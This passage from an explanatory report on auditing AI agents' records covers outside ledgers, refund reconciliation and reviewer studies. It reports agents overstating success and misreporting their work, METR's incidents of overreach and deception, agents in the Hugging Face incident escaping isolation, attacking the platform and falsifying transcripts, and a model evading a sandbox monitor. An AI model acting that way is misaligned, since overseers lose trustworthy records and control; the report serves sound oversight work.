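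The models also overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Each model labelled the quotations that did, but a mechanical check found a share 18 to 55 percentage points lower than the labels showed. An operator who has a model review transcripts shouldn't rely on the model's labels to tell whether the evidence is independent.

### The outside ledger, step by step

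In place of a better reader, Dai and colleagues added a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the run. They compared the two records as follows:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply. A recorder on the machine logs each process that starts, the code with which it exits and each file that changes.
2. The ledger links its rows by hash, and a public service timestamps the latest row. The harness can't write to this ledger or reach the model except through the proxy.
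3. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. Each record format needs its own splitting rule, 15 to 26 lines long.
4. The program looks for every unit of the logged model traffic in the harness's record. If the record lacks one, the harness omitted it.
5. The program looks for every unit of the harness's record in the ledger. If the ledger lacks one, somebody invented or rewrote it.
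6. The program sets aside text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. It recognises such text by its place in the record and never by its wording, since a forger could copy the wording.

The comparison found the false or missing entry in all 28 of the falsified aider runs. For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed. Reading one record at a time, the program then reported 64 of 66 alterations, and it reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. To check that the rules were strict enough to raise an alarm, the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

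In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because the run had ended before its last tool output went back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic didn't contain that output. After reading the records, the researchers added exemptions that reduced the false alarms to one. An operator who applies the method to a new harness should expect to make similar adjustments, and should make them on runs that aren't under dispute.

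The ledger covers both model traffic and system events because a harness can pass false results to the model as well as the auditor. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. But the system recorder had logged the test process exiting with an error code. Comparing exit codes exposed all 11 runs in which the harness changed a failure to a pass, with no false alarms on 14 honest runs. A browser harness could similarly edit a screenshot before sending it to the model, and only a record made outside the harness, by the browser or the website, would reveal the change.

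Nobody independently witnesses the prompts that the harness writes, so the comparison doesn't check them for invented content. The last tool output of a run may never reach the model, and then the ledger holds only the exit code of the process that produced it. One of the two missed alterations went undetected for this reason. When a model that knew the rules tried to insert false entries into 100 records, 35 passed the original check, all by repeating genuine text. A repaired check stopped all 50 attempts in the final round.

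The design also requires trusting the operator, who runs the ledger and could rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. When they later repeated the test on two more harnesses, the provider returned only about three-quarters of the copies, though all of those matched.

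The study is careful and unusually open about its failed predictions, but it covers only coding harnesses, fourteen short tasks and one operator. Tasks that last hours, or harnesses that handle images, might cause problems that did not arise here.

### From coding tools to a browser

The method would need changes to work for a computer-use agent. The ledger ignores text shorter than 20 characters. That was reasonable for code, but it would exclude a value such as "480.00", and a click may be only a pair of coordinates. A browser version would therefore have to match actions by their call identifiers and order.

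The comparison would also have to count the actions. The search for omissions checks only whether the text appears anywhere in the record, and on the first set of runs it missed 12 alterations because another copy of the removed or changed text remained elsewhere. If an agent clicked Confirm twice and paid two refunds, a record showing one click would pass such a search.

Screenshots would have to be matched by hash, which works only if the harness keeps the exact image it sent to the model.

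The closest test with browser agents comes from Kadu and colleagues. For their clinic and insurance tasks, they kept the pages the server sent, the images the model received, the access log and the final state of the database. They tested whether their checks would catch corrupted copies of these archives, such as one in which a change to the data appeared to come before the agent had loaded the old value. In one test, a GPT-6 model designed the cases from a description of the rules. The checks caught 24 of 26 corruptions and reached no verdict on the other two. In another, an AI agent built on Gemini designed the cases and wrote the program to create them. The checks caught 25 of 39 corruptions and accepted 12 as clean. They also rejected 3 of 16 good archives. Simple checks on the raw logs caught only 4 of the 39 corruptions.

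The researchers dispute 19 of the expected answers in the Gemini test, so its exact rates are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that cross-checking several records is much better than reading one log, and that a new system probably won't match the 64 out of 66 result. Detection depends heavily on who designs the corruptions.

### Reconciling refunds with the payment ledger

For the shop, the most useful outside record already exists, because its payment provider lists every refund it processes. Unlike the receipts signed by the receiving service that Figuera proposes, this list requires nothing new from the provider. Suppose the shop compares it with the agent's log for 12 June and finds the following, all invented:

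| Refund | Agent's log | Payment ledger | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-20931, order 4471 | €480.00 | €480.00, succeeded | The records agree |
| R-20934, order 4480 | No entry | €35.00, succeeded | The harness lost the entry, the agent took another route, or a person used the account |
| No number, order 4486 | €20.00 | No entry | The click failed, the shop's server never passed on the request, or the log entry is false |
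| R-20940, order 4490 | €60.00 | €66.00, succeeded | The form added a delivery charge, or someone edited the log |
| R-20947, order 4495 | €15.00, accepted | €15.00, failed | The provider accepted the refund but couldn't complete it |

The refund on order 4471 passes the two-way comparison, although it is the one that cost the shop €432. The agent did refund €480 and logged it correctly. The error appears only when someone compares that amount with the €48.00 on the support ticket. The two-way comparison tests whether the log is complete and true, so the shop has to check separately whether the agent did what it was asked.

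To produce such a table, the shop would work through these steps:

1. Fix the account, the period and the time zone. Without a common time zone, a refund issued just before midnight could appear on different days in the two lists.
2. Export all the refunds from the payment provider. The request that Stripe's *List all refunds* describes, for a large payment company, returns them in pages, with a field that indicates whether more remain. A script that stops after one page would make genuine log entries look invented. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should do the export, since that team could otherwise trim the list.
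3. Match entries by refund number, which the harness can copy from the server's response. If the number is missing, fall back on the order, the amount and the time.
4. Go through the payment ledger and look for each refund in the agent's log. Then go through the log and look for each entry in the ledger.
5. Compare the amount, currency and status of each matched pair, and compare the amount with the ticket.
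6. Investigate whatever remains, and check unfinished refunds again a few days later.

The matching works only if the log has enough detail. Nian and colleagues measure this with two scores, one for coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and one for whether each entry has the fields needed to reconstruct the action. A log of 200 entries that read only "submitted a refund" would get a perfect coverage score, but the shop couldn't match any of them to an amount.

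The comparison also needs to account for a refund's status, which Stripe's *The Refund object* lists as pending, waiting for further action, succeeded, failed or cancelled. A same-day comparison would find some refunds still pending, and these are neither matches nor errors. The final lookup matters most for the customer on order 4495, who would otherwise have received the agent's message about a refund but not the money.

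The link between the two records is weaker when the agent works through a screen. Stripe attaches to each event the identifier of the request that caused it, or leaves the identifier empty if the event was automatic. But when the agent clicks Confirm, the shop's server sends the request, so the identifier traces the refund only to that server. To trace it to a particular run, the shop has to save the run's number with the order or in the refund's metadata. Giving the agent its own login would help even more, because a refund missing from the agent's log could then no longer have been made by a colleague sharing the account.

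This comparison covers only refunds. If the agent also changed a customer's address or issued store credit, the payment ledger would not record it, so a perfect match on refunds would not show whether the agent logged those actions accurately.

### Choosing a second writer

The payment provider is one of several parties that could keep the outside record. These parties receive different information about the agent's actions, and the cheapest option is often one that already keeps a log for its own purposes.

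| Second writer | What it would hold for order 4471 | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service, such as the payment provider | The €480 refund and its status | Exporting and matching existing entries | Covers only its own service, and may not identify who or what acted |
| Mail gateway | Nothing, unless the agent emailed the customer | Low if the firm already runs one | Misses messages sent through other mail systems |
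| Network proxy | The request to type 480.00, and the browser's refund request if the proxy can decrypt it | About a millisecond per model call, plus storage | Handles passwords and session cookies, and misses traffic that goes around it |
| Operating system | A running browser and its connections | 2.9% average slowdown in one test | Records events without their meaning |
| Model provider | The screenshots and the request to type 480.00 | Retrieval, if the provider stores the calls | Doesn't receive the clicks or their effects, and may delete its copy |

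Web services' records give the best evidence of an agent's effects, but poor evidence of what information the agent had, since a page the server sent may never have reached the model. Access to older records can also be limited. Stripe provides full details of an event for 30 days and a summary for up to 13 months, so a shop that compares its records once a year would lose much of the detail. It should run the comparison at least monthly and save the results.

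A mail gateway is a natural choice for an agent that sends messages, because the gateway can log the recipient and compute the attachment's hash itself. The firm has to make sure all the agent's mail goes through it. If the agent can open a personal webmail account in its browser, a message sent from there won't appear in the gateway's log, so no comparison with the log will reveal it.

The proxy in Hearsay added a median of 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. Together with the recorder and the database, it took about 230 lines of code, excluding the comparison rules. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's record, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. To prevent the harness from bypassing the proxy, Hearsay put each GPT-5.5 run in an isolated network with the proxy as its only exit, and no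 connection got out any other way. A browser agent can't work under this restriction because it needs to reach websites. Its web traffic would have to pass through a proxy as well, and that proxy would need to decrypt pages that may contain other people's data.

An operating-system recorder makes the most sense for agents that run commands. Zheng and colleagues note that, from system events alone, an agent writing an analysis script looks the same as a hijacked one writing malware. Their tool therefore also traces which program started which, and checks whether file names and addresses from the model's replies appear in later system calls. The main advantage of recording in the operating system is that the kernel writes the audit trail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent, by contrast, writes its transcript into files that its own tools can modify. The advantage disappears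 if the agent has administrator rights and can turn the recorder off.

The model provider is the only party in the table that automatically receives the model's input, and the operator can't edit the provider's copy. That copy is therefore valuable in a dispute about why an agent acted. The provider is less independent if it also supplies the harness, since it would then be vouching for its own product.

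The other records also vary in how independent they are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes publishing three grades with every audit opinion, covering who carries out the audit, the technical base it runs on and the source of its evidence. By this standard, a proxy run by the shop's IT department is independent of the harness but not of the shop. Its record can be enough for a manager who wants to know whether the agent's log is complete, but a customer in a dispute with the shop has good reason to prefer the payment provider's ledger. Asking another copy of the same model to confirm the agent's log adds almost nothing, because the paper counts two agents on the same technical base as one opinion.

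Zhao recommends choosing a second system to record each class of consequential action, and routinely comparing its records with the agent's. The shop could use the payment ledger for refunds and the mail gateway for messages to customers. A log of model traffic, kept for a few weeks, would help explain any mismatch. Changes of address would need a log on the shop's own server, written under a separate account so that neither the agent nor the people who run it can edit the log.

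## How records come to be incomplete or false

The payment ledger contained a €35 refund on order 4480 that was missing from the agent's log. The shop can tell from this that its log is incomplete, but it can't tell the cause, which determines the remedy. A harness that drops entries needs a repair, while an agent that hides refunds should lose its access to the refund page.

| Cause | How it might look for order 4471 | What would expose it |
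|---|---|---|
| Software leaves a gap | The log stops before the click on Confirm because the harness crashed | The payment ledger, and a test run that leaves the same gap |
| The agent misjudges its work | The closing message gives €48 because the model never checked the amount | The refund entry beside the ticket |
| The agent shapes its account | The model notes that it refunded €480, then reports €48 | The note, or other evidence that the model had the right figure |
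| The agent interferes with the record | The log shows a click on Cancel, but the browser sent a refund request | A record that neither the agent nor its harness can write |

These causes can also combine. If a crash loses the entry for a wrong refund, the agent might resume without it and report that it had issued no refund.

### Gaps left by software

SWE-agent lost tool calls when the model sent several together, whether or not the calls mattered. Gaps caused by software usually follow a condition such as bundled calls, a timeout or a restart, and they affect harmless entries as well as embarrassing ones. So the shop can look for the same gap in runs where nothing went wrong, or recreate the conditions with a test refund. If the test entry also disappears, a bug is the likely cause. A gap that appears only beside wrong refunds is more suspicious, though one crash may have caused both the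 error and the missing entry.

An agent can also create a gap in the record by filtering a command's output before the harness logs it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the summary line, which showed the number of files checked and that the tool had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and the same summary line can appear alongside error messages. The harness had logged everything it received, but the filter would have removed any errors first.

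Gaps like these leave some disputes unsettled. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. They couldn't classify 56 of them because the surviving records didn't show the state of the work at the time.

### What agents get wrong about their own work

The same researchers compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, with the conversation and tool calls that preceded each report. In 162 reports (37%), the records contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. The researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

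Of the withdrawn claims that could be classified, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after pushing the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, but they didn't establish what the agents claimed. A refund agent could make the same mistake by reading a confirmation notice left over from the previous order.

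Browser agents also declare success too readily, at least on difficult tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests agents on sites altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared nearly every run on these sites complete, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. The other two, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but more than half of those had also failed. Failure rates on ordinary sites are presumably lower.

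In one of these tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a success response that the researchers had forged. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A network log would also contain the forged response, so only a fresh lookup of the order would show that no return existed.

A lookup also has to check that the contents are correct. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, between 41% and 58% of wrong completion claims concerned a file, record or setting that existed but had the wrong contents. Agents often checked only that a file was there or that a command had returned successfully. The €480 refund is an error of this type.

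### Summaries and abandoned plans

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence, because it leaves out nearly everything the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured this omission by comparing the agent's stated plan, its tool-call log and its final message in each of the 5,851 sessions in a release of SWE-chat, which contained 355,942 tool calls. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims. The researchers then sorted plans, actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command.

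On average, the agent's final message mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims, so much of this omission is ordinary summarising. But the message was a poor guide to the rest of the log. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The amount left out was also a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, messages omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log.

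The second part of the study asks whether reports drift back toward a plan that the agent has abandoned. For a report *R*, a plan *P* and a log *L*, it computes

drift = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skips the tests but reports all three steps. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3, or one third. A negative value means that the report is closer to the log.

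Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was exactly zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions. Drift correlated positively with the distance between plan and log (0.55), and the lengths of the three records explained little of this correlation.

Part of the relationship follows from how drift is calculated. Drift can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan, because when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. In the sessions that departed furthest, reports resembled the plan more than the log, which is more telling because the formula doesn't guarantee it. A reviewer who finds that an agent skipped a planned check should therefore be wary if its closing message mentions the check.

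The study's examples are easy to check against a log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained no command that would create one. Each claim about an outcome should therefore be linked to the action that checked it, or marked as unchecked.

An attempt to automate this check proved unreliable. On 99 claims, a language model judged that the log supported 67%, while a human coder accepted 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra, which caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them and 87% when given a procedure based on known kinds of error. About nine in ten of its flags under that procedure were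 correct.

These two studies both use SWE-chat, so they can't independently confirm each other. Neither covers agents that work through a screen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a suitable collection of runs by such agents and found that one candidate stored clicks and coordinates but none of the text the agent wrote.

### Accounts shaped to please or mislead

When agents misreport their results, they tend to overstate their success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control robots and state at the end whether they had succeeded. The agents correctly claimed success after 88% to 98% of successful attempts. After failed attempts, an agent running on Astra correctly reported failure 70% of the time, and two running on Opus models did so 37% and 29% of the time. Some of the other failed attempts may have ended without any claim, but random mistakes would be about as common after successes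 as after failures.

Training is one possible explanation for false reports of success. A model trained on an automated judge's scores will learn to write whatever the judge rewards, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which began adding assurances of success that raised the judge's scores without making its predictions more accurate. A model can learn to give users false reports in this way without aiming to deceive any particular user.

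METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). It found both in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

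These numbers don't show how often such incidents happen. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies supplied two anonymously. A language model graded each incident's severity within its tier. The finding about erased evidence is also limited, because an agent that successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

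According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The behaviour on hard tasks suggests that someone reading a record should pay most attention to runs where the task was difficult or impossible and the agent still reported success.

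### Tampering in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attacking agents were mainly looking for information about how the benchmark scored them.

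METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of these agents. Other AI models read most of the transcripts for the investigators. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the string, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were about 50%.

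At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some cases that the investigators found by other means. All the falsifications it found were small tests and easy to recognise. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering always concerned the automated scorer and never people.

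Agents also tried to change existing entries. They edited log files within their reach, but a separate mechanism had written the transcripts that METR received, so the edits didn't affect them. METR found no successful change to a past entry in the period it examined, which ended on 13 July. It couldn't rule one out, since good enough tampering might leave no trace. But it argued that if agents had managed this, there would probably also have been signs of attempts that went further than the small tests but fell short of a perfect forgery.

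Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers (isolated software environments) sometimes reset. Some agents tried to cause a reset to clear their recent history. METR saw no sign that they succeeded, but a reset caused by an agent could leave the same gap as an accidental one. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the log of the system that manages the containers.

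In this incident, keeping the transcript where the agents couldn't edit it protected past entries, but the results of tool calls still passed through software the agents could reach, so false results entered the transcript. An agent had to take visible steps to set this up, and a reader might notice those steps even if the false result looked normal. Otherwise, detecting the false result requires a record from the system that received the action, such as the payment provider's ledger.

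### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

METR could tell why the agents tampered because it had their reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Without it, a false tool result might have looked like a fault in the harness. METR also had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as mentioning gaining access to the scorer or learning about it, but the investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

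This reasoning is fairly good evidence, partly because the agents don't seem to have written it for an audience. They worried about a scorer reading their actions but apparently not their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, models may learn to produce it for that purpose, and their reasoning would then be as doubtful as a closing message.

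Many operators have little reasoning to read. Only 670 of the SWE-chat sessions, or 11.5%, contained a separate reasoning entry, and the median entry was 40 characters long. These entries were probably summaries of longer text that the developer never received.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In its spring assessment, METR found that the most advanced models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had difficulty controlling the content of their reasoning. But by December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The abstract of the underlying technical report,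 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened "faster than we anticipated".

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

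In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models become more capable. Better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model.

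An explicit statement of motive is still valuable, but its absence is less informative than it used to be. Refunding order 4471 takes four simple actions, and a current model could choose an amount without writing down any reasoning. If the reasoning field beside the 480.00 were empty, the amount could be a slip, a misreading of the ticket or a deliberate choice.

Reading only the actions isn't a safe substitute. In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try.

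### Telling error from intent

A false entry doesn't establish that an agent was deceptive, and sometimes even a complete record of its behaviour can't settle the question. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical environments that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the success report as a default way to end the run, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two.

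An agent's admission that it made a false claim isn't proof either. When a user objects, a model may agree simply because agreement is the expected reply. Yang and colleagues rightly used admissions to find disputed claims, then checked those claims against the records.

Evidence of intent must include some sign that the model had the correct information before it wrote the false statement. A screenshot showing 480.00 would be some evidence, but the model may have overlooked the amount. Much stronger evidence would be a written note that the amount was wrong, followed by a message giving the right amount, or a step that served no purpose except concealment. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent submitted malicious code to a private project under a title that described it as a draft for diagnostics. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that false title.

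For order 4471, the evidence suggests a mistake. The model typed 480.00 in a tool call that anyone could read, gained nothing by it and didn't try to hide it. Its claim to have refunded the order "as asked" was false, but that is consistent with the model never having compared the amounts. If the shop found a dozen such errors, all left out of closing messages that always reported the agent's successes, it would have good reason to suspect a bias. Training could have produced that bias without the model planning it in any individual run.

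The customer has €432 too much in either case, so the shop can correct the refund before it knows the motive. Motive matters more for deciding whether to keep using the model and how far to trust its other reports. In the incident report, the shop should write that the ticket and the payment ledger contradict the agent's message. It should use the word "deceived" only if the records show that the model had the right figure and acted to conceal it.

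## What human reviewers notice and miss

The support worker could have caught the mistake on order 4471 herself, because the amount on the ticket differed from the amount in the shop's refund entry. Whether she would have depends on what the agent's trace showed her and how she checked it. Several research groups studied reviewers in her position in 2026. Their samples are small, but in both experiments that compared a clearer display with an ordinary one, people were faster and more confident with the clearer one but did not clearly find more errors.

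### Errors that people read past

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve people, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a browser. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. The interface shows the trace next to a live view of the browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. The researchers then checked whether each person and agent together reached the right result, excluding attempts that hit the time limit or a technical fault.

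| Task | Wrong results | Usual or only error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed more items than the cart held |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll to the appetiser section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a ticket price |

The wrong cart is the one mentioned earlier, where the log listed three items but the browser held two. The participant had ordered pizza, garlic puffs and fries.

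In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

One participant knowingly accepted an incomplete result, saying that five of the six tuna recipes were "probably good enough". That is reasonable for a list of recipes, but not for a refund. Still, eight of the twelve participants either concentrated on the final answer or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. The agent's message that it had refunded order 4471 as asked would have given them no reason to open the trace.

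Software developers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day. How closely they reviewed the agent's work depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers also found that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025. The interviews show what experienced users say they do, which may be more careful than what they actually do.

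### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the long trace with three shorter displays of finished runs. The flowchart connected the agent's main actions with arrows. The citation display gave a written answer with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could still open the full trace.

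| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, and only two tasks per display had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People also spent the most time on the specification, which may explain some of its advantage. The ranking is a reason to test specifications further, but it doesn't establish that they work better.

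When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

A summary of an agent's steps can leave out a mistake in how it carried out one of them. For a refund, the summary would say that the agent opened the refund form, selected the amount box, entered the amount and confirmed, whether it refunded €48 or €480. A reviewer who approves this summary has checked that the agent's plan was sensible, but can't see that it entered the wrong amount.

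Reading the agent's process helps reviewers notice missing steps. One participant caught an error because the task required a review written by a parent, and the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewer had a child. Participants also compared the agent's steps with those they would have taken. They became suspicious when the steps differed, which was often useful, but they felt reassured when the steps matched, even if the agent had misread a page.

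Supporting evidence could falsely reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had several.

Leaving out the process also causes problems. People using the specification complained of losing context, and they returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The eight participants who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the original trace first on average, although it was the least liked display across all twelve participants.

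The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work and judged the result by the quality of the plan. But agents in the SWE-chat sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps, so a good plan is weak evidence of what an agent did.

### Faster reviews, but as many missed errors

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. When a participant selected a requirement or an assumption, the display scrolled to the passage and screenshot behind it and highlighted the relevant part. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the agent hadn't found enough information. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary trace for the other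 four.

The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. They treat a *g* of 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
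| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants gave 48 verdicts with each display, 24 of them on wrong answers. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of those 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 11 with the new display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. The gain in speed is also uncertain because its interval includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

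Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had made the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Software that relied on the trace would make the same mistake. For order 4471, it would tick "refund the amount requested" because the agent claimed in its closing message to have done so.

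A second experiment, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), found much the same pattern with a different tool, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the relevant text highlighted. Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the wrong answers, participants succeeded in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

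The time saved is still valuable, and it comes from skipping irrelevant steps. In 96 runs that the researchers annotated, only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling and abandoned searches. A short list of evidence also makes some gaps obvious. In one run, the agent answered from memory without using any page, so the tool would have no evidence to display.

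Reviewers who are shown selected evidence still need access to the full record, because the selection can omit the page that matters. The language model that chose the evidence missed about 14% of the relevant pages, and about 16% of the passages it highlighted were irrelevant or not visible on the page. It sometimes mistook the agent's reasoning for text on the website.

*HANSEL* restores a live page by repeating the agent's clicks on the real site. This is harmless for a search, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. A review page for actions like refunds should use the stored captures instead.

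Several features of these experiments limit what an operator can conclude. The tasks were mostly questions with one right answer, and participants could often repeat the search themselves, which may have reduced the differences between displays. A reviewer can't check a refund by repeating it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited only employees of one large technology firm, and their agents ran on GPT-4o and then GPT-5, both well behind current models. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes, which helps customers, but reviewers who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking. The participants in these experiments knew they were there to check answers.

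### Checks that could not have revealed the error

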